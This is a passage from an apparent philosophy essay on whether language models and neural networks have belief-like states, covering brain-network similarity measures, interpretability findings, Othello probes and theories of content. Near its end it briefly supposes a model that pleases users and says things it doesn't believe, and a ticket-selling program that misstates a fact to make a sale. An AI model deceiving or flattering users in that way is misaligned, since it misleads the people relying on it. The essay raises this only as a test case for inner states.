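r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²),

where ā and b̄ are the averages of the lists. It is 1 if the lists rise and fall exactly in step, and 0 if they show no tendency to do so. For the brain area and network A, it is 14.67/17.64, or 0.83. For the brain area and network B, it is 8/9.66, which is also 0.83.

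Another common measure is centred kernel alignment. First we subtract each unit's average response, so the brain area's responses become −3, −2, 2 and 3. Then, for photographs i and j, we multiply each unit's two responses together and add up the products for all the units. Calling the result Kᵢⱼ for the brain area and Lᵢⱼ for the network,

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²),

where the sums run over every i and j. For the cat and the bus, for example, K is −3 × 3 = −9. On this measure network A scores 0.93 and network B scores 0.86. The two networks tie on one measure and differ on the other, although their responses are the same in both calculations. Anyone who wanted to define a kind by its similarity to the brain would have to justify choosing one formula over another.

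### Eight people and a language model

Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues (2025), in *High-level visual representations in the human brain*, used brain scans of eight people who each looked at thousands of photographs of everyday scenes. The participants' only task was to report whether they had seen each photograph before. Other people had written five captions for each photograph. Doerig and colleagues gave the captions, but not the photographs, to MPNet, a language model that turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers called an embedding. They compared the embeddings with the scans in batches of 100 photographs (4,950 pairs of photographs per batch) and averaged each participant's scores over 54 to 100 batches.

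Scans are noisy and people differ, so even an excellent model would score below 1. The researchers therefore estimated a noise ceiling for each participant by correlating that person's list of differences with the average list of the other seven. If the ceiling is 0.4, a model that scores 0.3 matches that person's list three-quarters as well as the average of the other seven does.

The caption embeddings matched activity across the higher visual areas. When the researchers used them to predict the activity of individual voxels, the predictions came close to the level of agreement between participants. The researchers also estimated an embedding from the scans alone, searched 3.1 million stored captions for the nearest one, and obtained accurate descriptions of what participants had seen. Whole captions matched the higher areas better than lists of the objects in the scene, or nouns or verbs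 alone. Grammar contributed little, because shuffling the words of a caption hardly changed its embedding.

Doerig and colleagues acknowledge that the participants may have silently described the scenes to themselves to remember them. Part of the match would then be between one description and another. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) finds that changing the captions or the model also changes the match, and that machine-written captions often produce a closer match than those written by people.

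The type of language model seems to matter most. Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla (2026), in *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization*, compared scans of the same eight people with 17 vision models and 14 language models trained to predict the next word. In a region on the side of the brain that responds to people and animals, the language models matched better than the vision models. In the early visual areas and on the underside of the brain, the language models' scores were close to zero or negative. A negative score means that pairs of scenes with very different brain responses tend to have similar representations in the model. Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla suggest that models like MPNet do better in these areas because they are trained to give similar embeddings to similar descriptions. So whether language models organise scenes as the visual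 brain does may depend on how they are trained.

Scores also differ between brain areas. In *Vision-Language Models Align with Human Neural Representations in Concept Processing* (2024), VisualBERT, a model trained on pictures and text together, scored 0.48 in visual areas but only 0.10 in language areas, where no other model did better.

Researchers can also compare behaviour. Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, had models choose the odd one out of three objects 4.7 million times. The researchers used these choices to work out 66 dimensions along which the models arranged 1,854 objects. The arrangement matched activity in brain areas that respond to bodies, faces and places. Du and colleagues conclude that the models' representations have fundamental similarities to people's, though they aren't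 identical.

Text alone, however, seems to leave out some of the sensory and motor content of human concepts. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) compared how people and two GPT models represent 4,442 words. The models were close to people on features such as emotion but less close on sensory and motor ones, where the gap was smaller for the model that had also learned from images. If the concept of a lemon includes its sourness and the feel of squeezing one, a model might share only part of that concept's structure.

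### The dimensions that networks share

In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) investigated whether a vision network's resemblance to the brain depends on its design. They analyzed more than 200,000 dimensions from many networks, using 872 photographs that all eight people in the same set of scans had seen. A dimension is a combination of a network's units that varies independently of the other combinations. They measured each dimension's universality as the median of how well other networks' activity predicted it. They measured its brain similarity as how well the scanned brain activity predicted it, averaged over the eight people.

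Most dimensions appeared in only one network and had no match in the brain. A few appeared in nearly every network, and brain activity predicted these best. The correlation between how widely a dimension was shared and how well brain activity predicted it was 0.61 for 20 copies of a network that started from different random settings. It was 0.65 for 19 networks with different designs and 0.68 for nine that had learned different tasks, such as naming objects or solving jigsaw puzzles. In the later layers, the shared dimensions grouped photographs by subject, such as people, animals, food and sports.

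These correlations arise partly because shared dimensions tend to be those along which a network's activity varies most. When Chen and Bonner adjusted for this, the correlations fell to between 0.29 and 0.40.

Chen and Bonner also tested 20 untrained networks with random settings. This check is important because several popular methods of explaining networks give plausible explanations even of untrained ones, as Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. The title refers to a study in which standard brain imaging methods appeared to find responses to human emotions in a dead fish. The 20 untrained networks did share some dimensions, since photographs have regular patterns of light and dark, but those dimensions matched the brain much less well. Learning therefore seems to produce some of the structure that networks share with people.

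How much brains and networks have in common is less clear. Chen and Bonner reduced each trained network to its five most universal dimensions and found that its score on representational similarity analysis hardly fell, and on average rose slightly, so a good score depends on very few dimensions. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* finds that human vision spreads information about scenes over thousands of dimensions, and that different people share these too. A network could therefore score well against one person's brain and still lack most of what that brain has in common with other people's.

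### Why they might converge

Boyd's account of kinds requires something that keeps a cluster of properties together. For brains and networks, that something would have to lead both to the same arrangement. Minyoung Huh and colleagues offered one explanation in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). They argued that as networks become more capable and learn from more varied data, their representations converge on a shared model of the reality behind the data, whether they learn from pictures or from words. For example, a photograph of a dog on some grass and the sentence "a dog is lying on the grass" are both traces of the same scene. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things.

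Later studies support part of this. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language*, found the trend the hypothesis predicts. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that concepts learned from text alone converge on a common structure that matches human judgements and brain activity. But the trend has exceptions. In the study that tested VisualBERT, GloVe, an older and much simpler method that represents words by the other words that appear near them, matched the brain's language areas better than the newer models that learned only from text.

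These studies also can't rule out an alternative to the hypothesis. Nearly all the networks learned from photographs that people chose to take and sentences that people chose to write. They may therefore have converged on what interests people, and human brains share those interests. Chen and Bonner add that convergence by itself proves little, since networks trained to count the red pixels in an image would also converge.

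Rosa Cao, whose doubts about replacing neurons with chips concerned exact copies, has defended another explanation with Daniel Yamins. They argue that the harder a task is, the fewer workable solutions it has. Many devices, such as a simple light meter, can tell a white card from a black one, but very few can recognise a cat from any angle, in poor light and half hidden by a sofa. So if a network and a brain can both do it, they probably do it in similar ways. This is close to Block's Disney Principle, but it adds that the natural limits on how a thing can be built get tighter as its task gets harder.

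If the world alone shapes the arrangement, a network's task should matter little, as Chen and Bonner found. But if difficulty matters, networks with narrow tasks should have less in common with the rest. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) examined 162 vision models and found evidence for this as well. In one family, where each network had learned a single visual task, the networks had few of the shared dimensions, though tasks about the meaning of a scene produced more of them than tasks about its geometry. Across all the models, the shared dimensions predicted activity in the visual cortex of macaque monkeys and people's judgements of similarity better than the other dimensions did.

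### Where the match breaks down

Two different mixtures of light can look exactly the same yellow to us. Jenelle Feather and colleagues (2023) made images that are equivalent in this way for a network. They started from random noise and adjusted it until a layer of the network responded as it had to a particular photograph. The network then gave the resulting image the same label as the photograph, but when the researchers matched the responses of later layers, people and other networks often couldn't recognise anything in the image.

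The worked example shows how such an image can escape notice. Suppose someone adds a fifth stimulus, a patch of noise. Network A gives it 0, the same response as to the cat, while the brain area gives it 12. The number of pairs rises from six to ten, and the correlation falls from 0.83 to −0.18. Studies that use only ordinary photographs never include the pairs that would lower the score. Khalidi's test for a shared kind was whether findings about some members carry over to others in many circumstances. Findings about how people respond to photographs carry over to networks fairly well, but findings about what people can't tell apart do not.

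Research on grid cells also poses a well-known difficulty for Cao and Yamins's argument. Grid cells are neurons in rats that each fire at many places, arranged in a triangular pattern across the floor. Several teams reported that artificial networks developed similar units when trained to track their own position, which suggested that the task explains the cells. Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete (2022) trained a large number of such networks with different settings. Most learned the task, but few developed grid-like units, and only when the researchers made particular choices, especially about how to encode position in the answers the network had to learn. So the task has many solutions besides the rat's. Cao and Yamins could reply that tracking position in a small box is too easy to narrow the options much. But to avoid circularity, they would need a measure of difficulty that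 doesn't depend on whether networks converge.

A network that worked as the brain does would predict brain activity, but a network that predicts brain activity may work differently. In *A Metatheory of Classical and Modern Connectionism*, Guest and Martin (2025) use formal logic to examine how scientists reason with artificial networks, and conclude that the field often fails to follow important arguments through to their conclusions. The matches still have some value, because most systems couldn't predict responses to thousands of new scenes. But a good score is stronger evidence that the network and the brain arrange stimuli similarly than that they produce that arrangement in the same way.

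### Which units would a taxonomy sort?

Chemists classify elements by sorting atoms, but it is less obvious what someone would sort in an artificial network. One option is its neurons, each of which combines the numbers it receives into a single number, called its activation. Researchers at Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron was not "a natural unit for human understanding", because many neurons responded to mixtures of seemingly unrelated things. One neuron in an image network responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with too few neurons represents unrelated concepts using the same ones. Many researchers therefore trained a second network to separate the concepts, and studied that network instead.

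In October 2026 Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this had been a mistake, which Cammarata had helped to make. A preliminary audit of an open language model suggested that about 90 per cent of neurons have one main job when positive and negative activations are counted separately. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that both have. Other apparent mixtures make sense given how the neurons developed. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Cammarata warns that the percentage depends on what counts as one job.

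*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines both what activates a model's neurons and what they contribute to its output. One neuron adds the name "John" both in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in unrelated text about the author of the fourth Gospel. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases.

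Cammarata and colleagues at the company Goodfire also tested how well a neuron's description predicts its behaviour. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Another model used these to judge whether a neuron would fire in a given passage, and was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text. This is a modest version of what Khalidi requires of a kind, since knowing what sort of neuron it is lets us predict its behaviour in new cases.

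*Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activations they studied in one model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 models needed at once if their error was allowed to rise by the same amount. Within each family of conventional models, the larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In one family, the number needed for each word or piece of a word rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

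These results are compatible, just as a book can be long although every word in it is easy to understand. But they make it unlikely that a single neuron is the counterpart to Marie's belief that Paris is in France. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent something related to the fact. If the ticket-selling program has state S, that state is probably a pattern across many neurons, each of which is also part of other patterns.

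Comparisons with the brain can't show which units are the right ones. In network B, one unit separates animals from vehicles and the other separates the smaller of each pair from the larger. If we rotate the two axes by 45 degrees, each unit responds to a mixture of the two features, but all six distances and both of the network's scores stay the same. The arrangement that a brain and a network share is therefore a property of the whole set of units, much as temperature is a property of a gas and not of any one atom. Someone could accept everything Cammarata says about neurons and still think a shared kind would consist of larger patterns.

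### Why a perfect match would not be enough

As with the rat's place cells, a preserved structure doesn't show which state stands for what. If the brain area in the worked example swapped its responses to the cat and the bus, and to the dog and the car, all six differences would stay the same. The researchers can line up the two lists only because they know which photograph they showed each time. In computing the score, they therefore assume the link between each response and its stimulus, and that link is what a theory of content has to explain.

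The same structure can also fit more than one subject matter. Doerig's participants looked at scenes, while MPNet received only sentences about scenes. If similar scenes have similar captions, states that track scenes will have much the same structure as states that track captions. The match therefore doesn't show whether the model's states are about dogs on grass or about how people describe dogs on grass. Shea and Gallistel would add that a structure represents something only if the system uses it to deal with that thing, and none of these scores measures whether it does.

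Putnam's Oscar1 and Oscar2 are an extreme case. Apart from noise, their brains would score 1 on any of these measures, yet on Putnam's view they are thinking about different liquids. Nor would a low score show that two thinkers have different beliefs, because Putnam's point about variety applies here too. A geographer and a child may share a belief about Paris even if the geographer's brain arranges European cities by distance and the child's arranges them by rhyme.

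## Do language models have states of the proposed kinds?

Establishing premise 4, that some artificial system has states of the right kind, takes evidence about what a model's internal states do and how they came to do it, beyond any similarity to a brain. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, made an early systematic attempt to apply the main theories of content to language models. They concluded that the models represent the world, but left open whether the models have beliefs and desires.

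### Where a model keeps its states

A language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) in a prompt into a list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's list, and a small neural network then transforms the result. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. After "The cat sat on the", a good model gives "mat" a much higher probability than "aardvark".

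During pre-training, the model predicts the next token in passages from a huge collection of text. After each prediction, the training program slightly adjusts the strengths of the model's connections, called weights, to make the token that actually came next more probable. In fine-tuning, which usually follows, people rate the model's answers, and further adjustments make highly rated answers more likely.

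Something like a belief could therefore be found in a model's weights or in its activations, the numbers that pass through its layers. The weights normally stay fixed after training, while the activations change with every prompt. Goldstein and Levinstein compare this with the difference between dispositional beliefs, which Marie keeps while she sleeps, and occurrent ones, such as her thought when someone asks her where Paris is. The philosopher Grace Helton has argued that believing something requires being able to give it up when faced with strong evidence. Evidence from a user doesn't change a model's weights, but it does change the activations, which can affect the model's answers for the rest of the conversation. On this view, a model might have occurrent beliefs without dispositional ones.

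### A record of the board

Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as F5 D6 C3 D3 C4. Players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. The model never received the rules or a description of the board. It still learned to give legal moves high probabilities, and there are too many possible games for it to have memorised them all.

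To find out how, the researchers trained probes, which are separate programs that take in some of a model's activations and predict something from them. The probes predicted whether each square was black, white or empty, and were wrong for only 1.7 per cent of squares, or about one per board. The activations therefore carry information about the position, as informational theories of content require.

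However, the activations might have recorded only the list of moves, and the probes could have learned the rules during their own training and computed the position from that list. To rule this out, the researchers altered the activations and looked at what the model predicted next. Suppose it is Black's turn, with a black disc on c4, a white disc on d4 and nothing on e4. Black can play e4, because that traps the white disc. If d4 were black, a disc on e4 would trap nothing in that row. So if the researchers change the model's record of d4 from white to black, and no other line makes the move legal, the model should stop predicting e4. Edits of this sort changed the model's predictions to fit the altered board, even when no legal series of moves could have produced it.

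In another test, the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data. The model did equally well on the excluded games.

These results fit Shea's cluster well. The model produces a legal move from a vast range of positions. Training stabilised that outcome, and the model reaches it by processing states that correspond to the squares. Misrepresentation also explains its failures. If its record of d4 is wrong, the model may predict an illegal move, just as the cart with the dirty sensor stops in the wrong place. If Shea has described a real kind, there is a good case that an artificial system has states of that kind.

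But an Othello position is unusually easy for a text-trained model to represent, because the list of moves fully determines it. Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge that the rules are like a grammar that allows some moves and forbids others, so the experiment may not show that a model can represent physical processes. They also report later work by Vafa and colleagues on navigation and logic puzzles, in which models that did well on the usual tests varied in how coherent their internal records were.

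### From the board to Paris

Models trained on ordinary text show some evidence of similar structure. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used probes to read the locations of places and the dates of events from the activations of Llama 2, and the places formed a recognisable map. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3 grids of 0s that each contained a single 1. After examples that used only "north" and "east", the model could also tell when the 1 was in the south or west. It succeeded even when the researchers rotated the grids so that the usual labels no longer applied.

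The model had evidently learned how the directions relate to one another. But as with the rat's place cells, the structure alone doesn't determine what each state is about, because the model's "north" will fit whichever direction the examples call north. Goldstein and Levinstein accept this.

In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues tried to change what a model called GPT-J had learned about the Eiffel Tower. They gave it the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", scrambled the activations for the tower's name, and then restored the original activations in one part of the network at a time. Certain activations in a middle layer were especially important for restoring the answer "Paris". When the researchers adjusted that layer so that the model answered "Rome", it also generated advice to fly to Rome to see the tower. But Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*,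 points out that the edited model did not complete the reversed prompt "Rome has a tower called" with "The Eiffel Tower", though someone who had really changed their mind would. Shone and Dunlap found that facts usually depend on many neurons, which makes it hard to identify one state whose effects could be compared with those of Marie's belief.

Researchers at Anthropic found a pattern in their model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they amplified it, the model kept bringing up the bridge. Chalmers notes that other bridges could also activate the pattern, and that finding a *concept* of the bridge is different from finding the proposition that the bridge is large. To find a proposition, researchers must show how the model combines concepts. Feng and colleagues (2024) took a first step using stories about where people live. They used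 one probe to find names, another to find countries, and a third to match them, which let them extract the proposition that Greg lived in Italy. The method relies on a pattern that the activations for "Greg" and "Italy" share when the story links them, and so far it works only in very restricted settings.

### What did training select for?

According to teleological theories, a state can be right or wrong only if it has a function. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training supplies functions much as natural selection does. Weights that reduce the model's errors persist, as do traits that help animals reproduce. Mutations are random, whereas the training program calculates which way to move each weight, but both processes create a standard for success and failure.

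If states in a language model have functions because of what they did during training, the content of those states isn't derived just because people set up the training. Someone could object that people choose what a model learns to do, so any functions it acquires come from them, like those of the drinks machine in Panama. But shepherds chose which dogs to breed, and a sheepdog doesn't need a shepherd's interpretation to see a sheep.

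It is harder to say *which* functions the states have. Millikan would look for the condition that explains why a response succeeded in the past. When the model predicted "France" after "Paris is in", the prediction succeeded because the next word in the passage was "France". If the passage had come from a comic novel that put Paris in Belgium, "Belgium" would have succeeded instead. So perhaps the model's state means only *the next word is "France"*. This resembles the problem of whether the frog represents food or a small dark thing, but here the candidates are where Paris is and which word comes next in the text.

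Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, respond to a related argument, that models can't know anything because all they do is predict text. They say this confuses the goal of training with the means of reaching it. Natural selection favoured humans who reproduced, yet humans track the truth about some things as a by-product. Similarly, representing physics may be a good way to predict the next word of a physics textbook. Their reply shows that training on prediction doesn't rule out content about the world, but it doesn't show that training gave any particular state such content. The location of Paris helps to explain why so many passages put "France" after "Paris is in", but only indirectly. Under Shea's rule that the most direct explanation fixes content, a state that helps the model predict "France" would seem to be about the text rather than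 the city.

Fine-tuning may make a difference because, as Chalmers notes, it rewards true answers. The location of Paris then helps explain why an answer succeeded, as well as why authors wrote what they did. Goldstein and Levinstein cite a 2023 paper by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, who argue that training on human feedback helps ground the meaning of a model's text by giving the model the goal of pleasing its users. But raters reward what they *think* is true, so a state that tracked their opinions would do just as well as one that tracked geography, unless the raters checked the answers against the world.

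### Can text connect a model to the world?

Causal theories of content raise a related problem, which Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrate with a story about an octopus. Two people on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in their messages, and eventually impersonates one of the people. It manages small talk well, but then the person it is writing to invents a catapult and writes about it. Bender and Koller think the octopus will fail here, because it has never had access to the things the words are about.

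Goldstein and Levinstein reply that cats cause people to write about cats, and this writing affects a model's activations, so cats are causally connected to the model, though by a longer route than in vision. They also deny that a representation must be a cause or an effect of what it represents. A barometer reading can represent a coming storm because a fall in air pressure causes both. They add that a clever enough octopus could form hypotheses about whatever produced the messages, as scientists do about things too small to see, but they admit that there is little direct evidence that models form such hypotheses.

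Putnam argued that he could refer to elms without being able to recognise them, because he could rely on other speakers who could. This division of linguistic labour gives some support to the view that a language model's words can refer. But Putnam had seen other trees, and a sceptic can say that people can borrow reference from others only because some of their own words already connect to things. If so, a model trained only on text has no such words and cannot borrow reference.

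*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* sides with the sceptic, arguing that a text-trained model defines its tokens only in relation to other tokens, so their meaning can't become the model's own. Goldstein and Levinstein had pointed out that the same type of network can also learn from pictures. They also mention PaLM-E, which combines a language model with a robotic arm and can pick up a bag of crisps when asked. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* answers that systems that take in images or sound still rely too heavily on text and too little on their other inputs. That is evidence about how well particular systems use those inputs, but it doesn't show that a system of this type couldn't use them properly. The sceptic's original argument depended on the model having no input except text, so it doesn't apply to systems that have other inputs.

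### Meaningful sentences and thoughts

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, argues that a language model that prints "Paris is in France" has used a sentence, even if nothing in the model amounts to a thought. An ant whose track in the sand happened to spell the same words would not have used one. The model's words belong to a language that existed before it did, and a theory of how words get their meaning may require less than a theory of how thoughts get theirs. Grindrod rejects Mollo and Millière's approach, which applies theories of mental content to the models, and instead borrows a theory of word meaning from Gareth Evans. On this theory, some people keep the name "Paris" attached to the city through their dealings with the city, while others pick up the name and use it. A model could belong to the second group but not the first.

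Thoughts can also occur without meaningful use of words. Goldstein and Levinstein imagine someone who knows no French and pronounces French sentences from their sounds. This person has plenty of beliefs, but it is debatable whether the sentences mean anything when this person says them. So even if a model's sentence is about Paris, that isn't evidence that a state inside the model is about Paris. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* makes a similar objection to using Grindrod's argument to attribute a mind to a model. It adds that a model may not use the information that a probe can find in it. The Othello edits show that one model does use such information, but a probe's success doesn't show that other models do.

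Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, makes a bolder case for machines. Choi compares the number of independent outputs that a system can produce, N, with the length of its full description in bits, C:

I = log₂ N / C.

A table of single-digit multiplications has 100 entries of about 7 bits each, so I is 6.64/700, or roughly 0.01. Larger tables score lower. A program that multiplies numbers of any length has a fixed C, while N grows without limit. Choi says the program knows multiplication, while the table has only memorised it. If Searle's rulebook is finite, it must contain general rules of this sort, because it couldn't list the answer to every possible sum.

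Networks can fall on either side of this distinction. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained one to add numbers that wrap around, as hours do on a clock. It first memorised the examples, but later learned a general method that amounts to adding positions on a circle, and could then solve new sums.

Choi defines meaning in a subject as a selection and ordering of functions that produces correct outputs, wherever correctness can be specified. On this definition, syntax can be enough for meaning, contrary to Searle. But a shopkeeper can use a multiplication program to work out prices, and a farmer can use the same program to count cabbages planted in rows. Both get correct outputs, yet nothing in the program makes its states about money or cabbages. Choi leaves the origin of intentionality to be explained separately, so the argument doesn't establish premise 4.

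### What belief would add

A state could have content without being a belief. To find out how strongly a person believes something, researchers can offer a payment that rewards honesty. Suppose Marie announces a probability x that it will rain in Paris, and receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it rains and 1 − x² dollars if it doesn't. If she really thinks the probability is p, she expects to receive

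p[1 − (1 − x)²] + (1 − p)(1 − x²).

The derivative with respect to x is 2(p − x), so she does best by announcing p. With p = 0.8, she expects 84 cents if she says 0.8 and 80 cents if she says she is certain. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that nobody can pay a language model, and that money might not motivate it. Researchers instead have to look inside the model for something that marks sentences as true or false and helps determine what it prints.

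They propose four standards for such a state, all of which come in degrees. Roughly, they are:

- *Accuracy:* the model usually marks true sentences as true, at least on subjects it should know about.
- *Coherence:* its marks fit together, so that it doesn't mark both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true.
- *Uniformity:* it marks sentences about geography in the same way as sentences about chemistry.
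- *Use:* the mark affects what the model prints.

The Othello record does well on accuracy and use, but the model has only one subject. The edit to GPT-J had some effect on use but did badly on coherence. In 2024, Herrmann and Levinstein thought that existing probes for belief in language models had failed because they looked for the wrong thing. Their standards also serve a practical purpose. Herrmann and Levinstein wouldn't count a state that played the role of belief in a model if people couldn't easily interpret or measure it. That is reasonable for engineers who want to detect lies, but a natural kind could have members that nobody can measure.

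Chalmers wants to build a "thought logger", a system that would list a model's beliefs, goals and other attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the list might include the goal of winning and the 0.8 probability the program assigns to winning if it moves its queen. David Lewis posed a similar problem in 1974 when he asked how to work out what an imaginary man called Karl believes, desires and means from all the physical facts about him. Researchers can get much closer to all the relevant facts about a program than about Karl. But they don't have a complete theory for deriving attitudes from those facts, and Chalmers expects the work to take decades. Researchers use existing probes to look for belief-like states, and it isn't obvious how to extend them to goals. A model that represents a war could be predicting it, aiming at it or supposing it for the sake of argument.

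Goals matter because beliefs are supposed to work with desires to produce action. Goldstein and Levinstein found suggestive evidence of goals in experiments with economic games. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. An early version of ChatGPT proposed more generous divisions after it had played the player who accepts or refuses. But models gave very different answers to slightly different prompts, which Goldstein and Levinstein consider the most serious threat to the claim that models have beliefs and desires. One reply is that each conversation involves a separate agent with its own goals. Another is that the model always has the same goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says things it doesn't believe.

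The second reply makes the claim hard to test, since any inconsistency could count as a lie. To support it, researchers would need to find a state that stayed the same while the answers varied. The same test would help with S, the state in the ticket-selling program. If S kept registering that Paris is in France while the program told a customer otherwise to make a sale, there would be a better case for calling S a belief and for comparing the program's goal to a desire.

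### Theories built on human cases

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, suspect that philosophers have been applying the wrong theories to AI. They imagine Lucie, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because a network called SmartCredit has given her a score of 550. The bank can show her the network's ten layers of 128 neurons, but this doesn't explain why 550 is about her creditworthiness. The network learned from millions of old cases that human assessors had scored, and with different training data it might have predicted people's favourite films instead. Cappelen and Dever therefore explain its content by its history and surroundings. But they argue that existing theories of this type are modelled too closely on people and must be made more abstract before they can apply to AI. Kripke's account of names, for example, begins with someone pointing at a thing or describing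 it, which SmartCredit doesn't do.

This advice is compatible with premise 1, which starts from human samples. Physicists also began with familiar hot things before they found a definition of temperature that covered magnets. They had good reason to adopt that definition because of what it explained, and a revised theory of content would need a similar justification. If philosophers removed conditions only because machines failed to meet them, the fact that machines met the rest would not be evidence that they have states with content.

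Chalmers considers a view close to Lycan's, on which the nature of belief depends on undiscovered facts about human cognition. He objects that this view would be chauvinistic, since Martians or AI systems that seem to have beliefs might turn out not to have them. But the kind that scientists find in humans could also include Martians, as the kind that chemists found in lake water includes ice on distant moons. And a theory that treats belief as a natural kind should allow that some things only seem to have beliefs, as fool's gold only seems to be gold. Chalmers adds that we can in any case define "generalized" attitudes that don't depend on the details of human psychology. Engineers could work with such definitions, but a thermostat would have these attitudes too, so knowing that Marie and a model both had them wouldn't help us much in deciding whether findings about her beliefs apply to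 the model.

### Deciding that robots "believe"

Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* (2025), rejects the search for a hidden kind. On this view, belief is like extraversion. Something in an extravert's brain makes her outgoing, but being an extravert is just being disposed to act, feel and think in certain ways. Someone with a very different brain and the same dispositions would be just as extraverted. Similarly, to believe that Paris is in France is to have the right dispositions, whatever produces them.

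Schwitzgebel thinks belief partly consists of dispositions to have conscious experiences, so a robot that felt nothing would be at best a borderline believer. But people are likely to disagree for a long time about which machines are conscious, and meanwhile they will need a way to talk about what machines do. Schwitzgebel therefore defines *belief\**, which leaves experience out. A language model believes\* that Paris is the capital of France if it reliably says so when asked, brings it up where relevant, rarely denies it or claims not to know, draws the obvious conclusions from it, and keeps doing all this until it meets contrary evidence.

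In March 2025, Schwitzgebel thought that models met these conditions when the subject was common knowledge, such as the capital of France, but not in general. When asked which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered iron and then, a few lines later, cobalt. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the example is weak evidence about current ones.

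Robots will make such talk hard to avoid. Suppose a nursing robot has left some pills in a drawer and someone secretly moves them. When the pills are due, the robot goes to the drawer, finds it empty and asks whether anybody has moved them. The easiest way to explain this is to say that the robot believed the pills were there. People will find it awkward to say the asterisk in "belief*" aloud, and may eventually drop it. "Belief" will then have changed its meaning, and few people will care whether robots have beliefs in the old sense.

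If Schwitzgebel is right about what "belief" currently means, premise 1 is false of that word. No discovery about living tissue or neural networks could then show that something with all the right dispositions lacked beliefs. But Schwitzgebel also thinks that everyday talk is mixed, since people sometimes treat beliefs as inner causes, and that we can make the concept precise in more than one way. If so, whether premise 1 is true of "belief" depends partly on which way we choose.

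Beliefs could still support predictions even if no hidden kind underlies them. Brice Bantegnie, who defends a similar view in Studia Semiotyczne, notes that knowing that sugar is soluble helps us predict what it will do in water. We learn little else about sugar from its solubility, though, and salt is soluble too. Knowing that something belongs to a natural kind should let us predict more about it than that.

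A change in the meaning of "belief" also wouldn't change the facts about inner states. If people on Earth imported XYZ and came to call it "water", they would eventually be right to say that a glass of XYZ contained water, but chemists would still find two different liquids. Similarly, a decision to say that robots believe things wouldn't affect whether a robot's states are of the same kind as Marie's.

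Belief* also doesn't settle whether a model has original intentionality. A model meets the conditions for belief* largely by printing sentences that mean Paris is the capital of France, and those sentences get their meaning from how people use English. The nursing robot is a better candidate, since it goes to a particular drawer whether or not anyone interprets what it prints. Researchers could test whether one of its internal states tracks where the pills are, and whether altering that state would send the robot to a different drawer.
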